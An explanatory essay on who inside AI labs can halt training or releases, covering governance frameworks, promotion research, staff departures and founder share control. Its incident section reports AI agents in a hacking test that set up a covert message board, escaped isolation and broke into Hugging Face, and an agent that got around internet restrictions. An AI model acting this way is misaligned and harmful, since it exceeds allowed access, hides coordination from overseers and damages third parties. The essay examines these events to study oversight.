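Any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the whole factory by pulling the andon cord, and a rule forbids anyone from punishing them for it. American regulations provide for similar "stop-work authority" on offshore oil and gas installations, and protect nuclear workers who raise safety concerns. Launch controllers also do not have to interrupt a superior to object, because the director asks each of them directly. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, at Tenerife in 1977, a junior officer doubted the captain's decision but did not insist. Airlines now require captains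 to answer a co-pilot's doubts.

A ban on punishing objectors is hard to enforce if a manager can quietly pass them over for promotion a year later. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want objections to an AI company's major decisions to come from people whose pay and promotion do not depend on approval, and would keep the objectors' names out of the public record. They present the older practices as analogies, not as proof that the same rules would work in AI. A factory worker can often see a defect on the line, but the evidence that an AI model is dangerous may be much less clear.

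### Rival companies as parallel reviewers

Sah and Stiglitz built their model mainly to compare whole economies. Large firms may be hierarchies inside, but together they form a polyarchy, because a project that one firm rejects may be accepted by another. This is one of the main attractions of a market. If a single office decided which inventions to develop, nobody else could take up the ones it rejected by mistake.

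A bad project that one company rejects can also go ahead at another. Suppose every AI company puts its releases through two reviews in series, with the pass rates used above, so each approves 9% of bad projects. If three companies independently consider the same bad project, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.91³, or about 25%. With five companies it is about 38%, which is higher than for one company with a single reviewer. These figures would be lower if the companies tended to think alike, or if the project were so expensive that few could attempt it.

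In the Sah–Stiglitz model, firms in a polyarchy have a reason to be strict because they bear the losses from the bad projects they accept. That reason is much weaker when outsiders bear most of the harm. A company might even relax its standards, reasoning that a rival will go ahead anyway. Each rejection also leaves a worse mix of projects for other firms to review. In the single-reviewer example, 78% of the projects that one firm rejects are bad, and a rival may not know that anyone has rejected them. Sah and Stiglitz note that firms could apply a different standard to such projects if they labelled their rejections, though labelling has a cost.

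In September 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues explain that a company that pauses by itself could lose years of work and its place among the leaders without making the world any safer. To put rival companies in series, some body would need the power to refuse projects on behalf of all of them, through a law or an agreement that binds every company able to do the work. If that body wrongly refused a good project, no other company could take it up.

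## Who decides what is trained and released inside an AI lab?

A company that decides to slow down, alone or with its rivals, needs people who can halt the work. An AI lab's most expensive decisions are about committing chips to training runs, each of which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Its most public decisions are about releasing the finished models. Companies publish rules about release, but outsiders know who gets the chips mostly from interviews.

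### Who gets the chips

In an October 2025 interview, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Fidji Simo, who ran the product side, decided how to split the company's computing power between research and products. He said the chief scientist and the head of research decided how to divide the research share. Mark Chen, the head of research, told the journalist Ashlee Vance later that year that he and the chief scientist regularly ranked about 300 projects.

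Below that level, staff had a lot of freedom. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that when he joined he asked for the next quarter's plan and learned that there wasn't one. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and others joined the ones that looked promising. Three or four prototypes of the company's coding tool, Codex, were circulating before OpenAI decided to launch one. So an experiment that used few resources needed only one willing person, as in Sah and Stiglitz's parallel arrangement, while one that used a lot also needed the approval of the people who ranked the projects.

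A team that is promised computing power may not get it if the team cannot enforce the promise. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on the control of very capable AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he left in May 2024 that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, described looser rules in a 2024 interview with the news site 36Kr. He said any researcher could use the company's training chips without approval. People mostly chose their own tasks, and management added staff and chips once an idea showed promise. DeepSeek was much less well known then, and these habits may not have lasted. Liang was talking about research and did not explain who could block a release.

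Meta set more of its research direction from the top. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Shengjia Zhao would set the research agenda of a new "superintelligence" lab, working directly with Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer. Yann LeCun, who had led AI research at Meta for years and then left, objected in a January 2026 interview with the Financial Times that you don't tell a researcher what to do. At Google, chief executive Sundar Pichai moved the teams that build large models into Google DeepMind in April 2024, partly to bring the work that needs the most computing power together. The announcement did not cover how Google DeepMind would divide its chips among its teams. Anthropic's main safety policy names the people who sign off on a model's risks but does not specify how the company divides its chips among projects.

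It is even harder to find out who may start a large training run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists the officers who may propose changes to the document, but not those who may start a run. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. OpenAI's stated aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a "safety case", a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable.

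### From test results to release

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The company may not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Astra, a model that OpenAI was developing in mid-2026, came under these rules. On August 7, after preliminary tests, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. The company's policy is to treat a model as over a threshold in some cases where it cannot rule this out, so it did not need to be certain.

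OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership approves or rejects these recommendations, so it can release a model against the group's advice or hold back one that the group would accept. The Safety and Security Committee, whose members sit on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, oversees these decisions.

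OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that the company's risk thresholds would allow. OpenAI confirmed this power in October 2025 in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The following month, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted a release.

OpenAI suspended much of the work on Astra, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was delaying the model's release. OpenAI described these decisions as its own without naming the people who made them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the advisory group asked for the delay and the leaders agreed, or the leaders acted first.

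OpenAI also judges for itself whether a model has crossed one of its risk thresholds. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) raised this problem after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July. One sign of Critical capability is the ability to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. European law requires leading developers to have a policy of this kind, but Fortune describes OpenAI's framework as a voluntary commitment.

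The *Frontier Governance Framework* did little to change who decides. OpenAI (2026) introduced it to explain how the company meets new Californian and European rules. The company kept the older *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation, and refers readers to it for more detail on release decisions. OpenAI must now record why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and cannot release a model whose remaining risks are too high. The board of its Irish subsidiary also oversees these risks for European purposes.

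OpenAI made a larger change in November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divided a model's life into three stages (research, use by OpenAI's employees and use by outsiders) and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The review before internal use matters because employees can give a model access to code and internal systems long before any customer uses it. However, OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee. If that wording is exact, some models could move from research to internal use without either body looking at them.

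Anthropic has given the final decision to fewer people. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. The company had appointed Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer, so one of its research leaders also judged whether its products were safe. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, notes that Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors.

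According to the same comparison, a Google DeepMind model that reaches an alert threshold needs a response plan, which "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve. The policy's examples of these bodies include the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. A body that has to approve a plan can presumably cause delays by refusing, but because the policy names these councils only as examples, it is unclear which would have to agree.

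| Who | Advises or can stop? |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advises |
| OpenAI's leadership | Can stop training or release |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can stop a release |
| Board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary | Oversees risk in Europe; the framework gives it no explicit power to stop a release |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 rules) | Can stop training or release |
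| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Receives high-risk cases; its direct power is over board seats |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Approve response plans, so can probably delay |

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of such policies. Meta's February 2025 framework, for example, calls for stopping development of a model if its risk is critical. A company with such a rule can still fail to notice when it applies.

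### How a warning failed to move up

Rules about release do little to contain a model that causes harm before its release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, were taking a test of hacking ability, and many were trying to find the answers online. The timeline in OpenAI's technical report shows what people at the company knew at each stage.

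On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note in a shared software store asking other agents for a missing file. The agents were supposed to be working separately, but others found the store and began using it as a message board. By May 26, some had found a way onto the internet. At about that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access.

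A security tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced the activity to agents in the hacking test and learned of the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents were using the store so heavily that it crashed. Responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it, so they took it offline and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders responsible for this response did not know about the message board or why communication between the agents mattered.

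OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7. Within a day or so, agents had a new message board and were back on the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face. When Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an intruder had been in its systems, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI's investigators didn't connect the attack with their own agents until July 20, after another alert.

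The problem in this account resembled the one in Garicano's model, where a hierarchy works only if staff recognise which problems to pass up. The June responders found the message board but treated it as something that could wait. That mistake is easier to understand in a test of hacking, where an agent probing the network may look like the test working as intended. The team that noticed forbidden internet access in May had evidence that the leaders handling the crash in July needed. Nothing in the account suggests that a senior manager heard the full story and chose to carry on.

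The on-call staff also had a good deal of real authority. Many people above them had the formal authority to stop the test, but they would have had to know that there was something to stop.

OpenAI concedes that some early signs could have led to an earlier response. It estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident, so the new system may do less well on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI also has an interest in how the incident is portrayed, because outside lawyers helped run the response and California has since sued. In its account, OpenAI does not identify the team that saw the message board in May or say whom that team told.

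The company has promised to "clarify decision rights" for such incidents, including who may pause or end the work. After the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams now have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, the test continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it.

### Two pauses

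Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped using its strongest models in research wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, and later restored the work piece by piece. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, it also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Altman announced the decision, but neither his statement nor the company's post says who gave the order.

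After the two weeks, the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra. Smaller training runs and tests went ahead, and safety research was among the first work moved to the new, more secure systems. Altman still expected to release new models soon. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that he said the pause would affect later releases.

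OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no dollar figure. It estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that the engineers could work on security. 刘 also reports that OpenAI's operating loss had by then grown from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, and that some investors were disappointed that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's.

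The August stop partly followed existing rules. ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reports that, because Astra might be over the Critical threshold, OpenAI's policy required stronger safeguards before the work could resume. The pause is therefore better evidence that rules constrain the company than a purely improvised one would have been, although the very public failure OpenAI had just suffered may also have prompted it.

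The second pause followed another escape, on September 20, when an agent in a training run found a gap in the internet restrictions and used it to put questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring worked, but according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the run did not stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. Under the rule OpenAI had described a month earlier, staff were supposed to pause the work within half an hour if they could not dismiss a serious alert.

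OpenAI permanently stopped training that model. It then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The pause did not cover less capable models or use of the most capable ones without tools. UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access* dates the restart of reinforcement learning and internal use to October 1, 11 days after the escape. OpenAI again presented the decision as the company's and did not name who made it.

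OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Before it resumed training, it had AI agents look for ways out of its systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of the services that OpenAI had kept connected for purposes such as logging, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

OpenAI has also built a central system, described in *Control Room*, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If the system fails, the models stop too. This would have helped in September, when the automatic stop failed. But the 35 seconds begin only once someone has decided to stop the model. In June the on-call staff thought a stop was unnecessary, and in September people were unsure whether to stop the run.

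### Would a stop hold under competition?

The two pauses are good evidence that OpenAI's leaders can halt valuable work and sometimes will, but weaker evidence of what would happen if a rival were about to overtake the company. A lab with a three-month lead can stop for 11 days and stay ahead, which a lab with a one-week lead could not do. Holding back the largest run was probably a harder test because it lasted longer, but OpenAI's statements do not show how much ground it lost.

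Both pauses also followed incidents that made carrying on look reckless, and the company announced both as its own decisions. They are therefore weak evidence of whether the advisory group or the board committee could make the leaders stop when they wanted to continue. Better evidence would be a case in which one of those bodies objected to a profitable release, with no scandal in the news, and the company held the model back until it had resolved the objection. Such a case may already exist, but the public cannot learn from it because Kolter has not discussed past decisions.

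Written policies have tended to make allowances for competition. When OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in 2025, it allowed itself to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, on conditions such as publicly admitting the change. Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safety measures fell behind. Kaplan told Time magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

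Even so, both companies have since slowed down without an agreement binding their rivals. The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning* reports that Altman said in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI complains that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. It wants common standards so that the more careful companies do not fall behind.

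Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. A company could describe a disappointing training run as a safety pause, and some online commentators suspected this in August. Records of how many chips each project used would help settle the matter if someone independent could see them and talk to the staff.

In November, OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to some of its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. One of them, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation with any employee the company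 has not approved in advance. None of the four can read the company's internal messages, where staff might well argue about whether to stop a run.

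## How are people chosen for positions inside a technical firm?

Whether anyone inside a lab argues for stopping a training run depends partly on who works there and who is senior enough to be heard. Hiring limits who could ever hold authority in the firm, and promotion gives authority to some of them. Departures then change who is left, often in ways that nobody at the company planned.

### Promotion as a prize

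In 1981 the economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen described promotion as a tournament, in which workers compete for a better-paid post and the firm gives it to whoever performs best. The firm only has to rank the workers, which is often easier than measuring exactly what each person's work is worth.

Suppose two engineers are competing to become team lead, which pays $40,000 a year more. If working an extra hour a week raises an engineer's chance of winning by one percentage point, that hour is worth $400 a year to him. If his bosses judge engineers poorly, luck matters more. If the hour then adds only half a point, it is worth $200, and the firm would have to double the raise to get the same effort. Research is hard to judge, so a lab that relies on promotion tournaments like this one may need to offer large raises. Competing for the same post also gives the engineers a reason not to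 help each other.

Another purpose of a promotion is to put a suitable person in charge. The two purposes conflict when the new job needs different skills. In 1969 the psychologist Laurence Peter and his co-author Raymond Hull joked that employees rise until they reach a job they cannot do, and stay there. Economists now use "Peter principle" for a more modest claim, that firms promote people who excel in their current jobs instead of those who would make the best managers.

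Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, tested this claim on 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011. The firms promoted 1,553 of them to management. A worker with twice the sales of an otherwise similar colleague was 32% more likely to be promoted in a given month. Doubling sales would move a typical worker only from the middle of the firm's sales ranking to about a third of the way from the top.

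Benson and colleagues judged managers by how each worker's sales changed under different bosses, so a manager got no credit for inheriting a strong team. Among 1,039 new managers, those who had sold twice as much as others before promotion had subordinates who sold 6.1% less. The estimate is imprecise, and chance alone would produce a link this strong about one time in twenty. Among managers who took over a team of strangers, the drop was about 7%, and the evidence was somewhat stronger.

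This comparison could mislead if firms promote weak sellers only when they show exceptional promise as managers. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at people who were promoted only because their firm happened to be promoting many people that month. In this borderline group, too, the stronger sellers made worse managers. The researchers estimate that choosing purely for managerial ability would have given firms managers who were 30% better, measured by their effect on subordinates' sales. Workers who had shared sales with more colleagues tended to become better managers, but they were not consistently more likely to be promoted.

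The firms may still have had good reason to promote their best sellers, since everyone might sell less if they stopped. Firms whose managers ran large teams gave less weight to sales and more to collaboration, which is consistent with weighing the harm a bad manager can do against the motivation that the chance of promotion provides. The Global Network for Advanced Management (2018) cautioned in an article on the research that the pattern might not hold outside sales. Technical work may well differ, because an engineer's boss often has to judge the work itself. Artz and colleagues found that people are happier under a boss who could do their job, which is a reason to give technical skill some weight.

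### When a lottery does better

Pluchino, Rapisarda and Garofalo (2009), in *The Peter Principle Revisited*, simulated an organisation with 160 posts on six levels. Each person had a competence score from 1 to 10. People left when they turned 60 or if their score was below 4, and the firm filled each gap by promoting someone from the level below. The simulation added up everyone's competence, giving more weight to senior posts, and compared the total with its starting value.

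The results depended on what happened to competence after a promotion. In one version, people kept their old score, give or take a point. In the other, they drew a new score at random, so skill in the old job was unrelated to skill in the new one.

| Whom the firm promotes | Change if skill carries over | Change if skill is unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The best | +9% | −10% |
| Someone at random | +2% | +1% |
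| The worst | −5% | +12% |

If people's skill in their current job is unrelated to their skill at managing, a firm can expect an average manager whomever it promotes. Promoting the best worker therefore loses an excellent worker from the old job, whereas promoting the worst removes a bad one.

Pluchino and colleagues recommend random promotion, or a nearly even mix of the best and the worst, to a firm that does not know which version is true. *The beneficial role of random strategies in social and financial systems* (2012) even calls this "always a winning choice". It is safe because it gains a little either way, but it never has the highest average. On the figures in the table, a firm should promote its best people if it thinks the chance that skill carries over is above about 61%, and its worst if it thinks the chance is lower.

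Promoting the worst performers would be a bad policy in a real firm, because staff would soon compete to do badly. The simulation leaves this out because its workers have fixed scores and do not respond to incentives. It also lets the firm judge workers only by their performance in their current job. Real firms can look for signs of managerial ability, such as the collaboration that Benson and colleagues measured, and using these signs should work better than promoting people at random.

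### Rank without managing

Many technical firms use a dual career ladder to reward good engineers with promotion without moving them into management jobs that may not suit them. One ladder runs through team lead to director, and the other runs through titles such as staff engineer and principal engineer, with similar pay at each step but nobody to manage. IBM has had a top technical rank, IBM Fellow, since the 1960s. Benson and colleagues cite research suggesting that workers value managerial titles partly for their status and how they look on a CV, and a technical title could offer some of the same benefits.

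The evidence on whether dual ladders work is thin and mostly old. In the 1980s the management scholars Thomas Allen and Ralph Katz asked engineers and scientists at nine American organisations whether they would rather climb the managerial ladder, climb the technical one, or work on challenging projects regardless of promotion. Many preferred the projects, especially older staff. This suggests that a technical title has little appeal to some of the people it is meant for, but it does not show whether firms with two ladders end up with better managers. A better test would compare how well subordinates performed under newly promoted managers before and after firms introduced a technical ladder.

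A principal engineer may also have a high rank but little power. If a few managers decide who gets to use a lab's computing power, a senior specialist has real authority over research only as long as those managers take her advice. OpenAI and Anthropic call most of their technical employees "member of technical staff", so outsiders can't tell from the title who has influence.

### The market for AI researchers

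AI labs choose researchers from a small pool. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, cites one technologist's guess that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number had grown by the time it was published, but few people could push the technology further. The commentary puts pay for standout researchers at $5 million or more a year.

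In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that only a few senior hires could expect anything like that. Shengjia Zhao moved from OpenAI to Meta and went on to set the research agenda of its superintelligence lab.

Researchers sometimes change firms for reasons other than pay. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Anthropic's rapid growth explains some of this difference, but its reputation also helped. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on the first stage of model training, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026 because of its work on safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

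Founders also recruit through people they already know. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, and the company has hired from the wider circle of people who worry about AI risk. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, after nearly seven years of studying such risks there, to help design the character of Anthropic's models. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had joined Anthropic earlier the same year.

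Brookings mentions an urge at some labs to hire only "true believers", who will be less critical. At Anthropic, at least, people can believe in the mission and still think AI is dangerous. Coxon wrote that staff there understood the danger well but thought no other company would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). If Marks is right, promotion is not removing the people who worry, though a lab could still be selecting people who worry but will build the technology anyway.

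### Who leaves and who remains

In a fast-growing company, hiring can change the mix of opinion among staff more than resignations do. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees and 100 of them think it is moving too fast. Over a year, 30% of these objectors leave, compared with 10% of everyone else. The lab then hires until it has 1,500 people, and 5% of the new hires are objectors. It ends the year with 101 objectors, but their share has fallen from 10% to 6.7%. If objectors had left at the same rate as everyone else, their share would still have fallen to 8%.

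Counting departures may understate the loss if those who leave were also the most willing to speak up. Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality may be the first to leave an organisation, depriving it of some of its best critics. Those who stay may also change. Coxon told Time magazine that many of his colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and were just trying to make their own work as safe as possible.

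Coxon resigned in September 2026, accusing both of his former employers of "gambling with our lives", and left the industry. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had been at Anthropic for four months and gave up shares he would have started to receive after six. Giving up the shares is fairly strong evidence that he meant what he said. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors but feared what it would do as the pressure grew, so his resignation is weak evidence that Anthropic had behaved badly.

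David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left a few weeks later. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his complaint that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next and not taking enough care. He wanted labs to learn from fields with long experience of dangerous technology, such as aviation and nuclear engineering. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for this, but found it nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

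Several other people with safety or ethics roles left OpenAI in the summer of 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems team, and Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* warns against assuming that they all left for the same reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes Altman partly explaining earlier departures by saying that his "vibes" don't fit with much traditional AI safety work. A chief executive who thinks this may put off safety researchers without refusing to hire any. Companies can also remove critics. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, for reasons they dispute, and this may affect who speaks up next.

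### Should people who worry stay?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026). He grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, but argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main aim of releasing the next model. He asks those who leave to join efforts like LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to build AI intended to be safe by design.

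Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, at Anthropic. He agrees with much of this but has stayed. He puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He believes Anthropic is trying its best, though it has no plan yet for controlling AI far more capable than people. According to *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (Financial Express, 2026), he considers the risk from present models low but worries about what they might lead to. That leaves some time for research, which is one reason to stay.

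The most common argument for staying is about replacement. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, explains that many safety researchers feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton left to join METR, where he hopes to show that independent checks are possible. The replacement argument is stronger for a safety researcher with rare skills than for someone whom many equally careful applicants could replace. It also does little to establish whether a replacement would affect the company's decisions.

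In some ways, safety researchers can get more done inside a lab. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *reasons for and against working on technical ai safety* says that colleagues at a lab answer technical questions faster, though not necessarily better. Researchers inside a lab can also press for changes in policy. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an observer who credits the three dismissed researchers with central roles in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack and in work on a shared standard for monitoring AI models. One of the three, Jasmine Wang, guessed that the 1,386 people who signed a July letter asking for ways to slow AI development were 8–10% of all staff at the leading labs. If that is about right, many people who wanted a slower pace still worked at those labs that summer.

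Others stay so they can raise the alarm if something goes badly wrong. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that this will work for most people. Labs are likely to keep their most important information to senior staff, and to restrict it further as the stakes rise, so a junior engineer who stays for this reason may never see it. A person may also get only one chance to raise the alarm, and would need clear evidence to be believed.

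Resigning can be a way to raise the alarm. Mint reports that Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views, and Hubinger and Marks publicly confirmed parts of it. A resignation probably has less effect when it follows many others that year.

A lab could measure how much departures change its staff's views by asking everyone the same anonymous questions every few months, such as whether they would delay the next release. An independent body could link each person's answers over time. If support for delay fell, the linked answers would show whether the people who favored it had left, or whether people who stayed had changed their minds or become more cautious about what they say.

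To see whether the company's conduct changes after a resignation, researchers would need records of how often staff object to a release, how often managers act on the objections, how long testing lasts and how much computing power safety research gets. Comparing these records before and after the resignation would not be enough, because people may leave when they see standards slipping, and the standards might have kept slipping if they had stayed. Studying safety researchers who left for unrelated reasons, such as a sick parent, and comparing their old teams with similar teams that lost nobody would be more informative. Anthropic's recent stock market listing might provide a larger test. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reports that the listing made many employees millionaires and some billionaires, so people with no complaint about the company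 may leave because they can afford to.

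## Who chooses the people who run an AI company?

Employees who got rich when Anthropic listed own part of the company, but that gives them little say in who runs it. Many technology companies have multi-class shares. Typically, the founders keep shares with ten votes each and the public buys shares with one vote each.

Suppose a founder holds 10 ten-vote shares and the public holds 100 one-vote shares. Each side has 100 votes. The founder therefore has half the votes with 10 of the 110 shares, which is 1/11 or about 9.1% of the company. More generally, if she owns a fraction x of the company, all in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one-vote shares, her fraction of the votes is

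10x/(10x + 1 − x) = 10x/(1 + 9x).

With 5% of the company she would have 34% of the votes, and with 20% she would have 71%. Her control can shrink if the company issues more shares. If it sold another 50 one-vote shares, her 100 votes would be 40% of the total.

SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI lab xAI, first sold shares to the public in June 2026. Elon Musk, its chief executive, holds most of its ten-vote shares, and only the holders of those shares can remove him from the job. This rule makes him even more secure than the formula implies. In the example above, it would let six of the founder's ten shares decide the outcome, even though they are only about 5% of the company and even if the owners of all 100 public shares disagreed. The board of most companies can dismiss the chief executive by a majority vote, but Musk can be removed only if he votes against himself or first gives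 up most of his ten-vote shares.

Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google, also have ten-vote shares. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta with roughly an eighth of its shares. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have just over half the votes at Alphabet. Neither has run the company day to day since 2019, but they could still replace the directors who oversee its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Other shareholders can propose a policy change at such a company but cannot pass it without the founders' votes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Shareholder activists had tried for years to raise the issue at Meta's annual meetings.

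### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026, with a more unusual structure. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the American securities regulator, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, and the founders as individuals | One per share on general matters, but at most 49.9% of the total |
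| F (one share) | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% on general matters |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

The F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many new shares the company issues. *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the seven founders own about 10% of Anthropic. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the F share. If all seven did so, they would own about 0.2% of the company and still control 50.1% of the general vote.

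Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), but neither has an ordinary vote. They still have influence because Anthropic depends on their computers. It has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's.

Each founder has one vote on how to use the F share, and a majority decides. As Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, any four of the seven can therefore control it. That makes Dario Amodei, the chief executive, less powerful than Musk, because he needs at least three other founders to vote with him. Libnanews adds that some decisions need more than a simple majority.

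If the founders are deadlocked, the F share's votes follow those of the A shares. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three against three over a proposal. If 60% of the votes from A shares are in favour, 60% of the F share's votes are too, and the proposal passes. A deadlock therefore leaves the decision to ordinary shareholders, though the founders are large shareholders themselves. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts their combined A holdings at about 1.7 billion shares, including some options and other rights.

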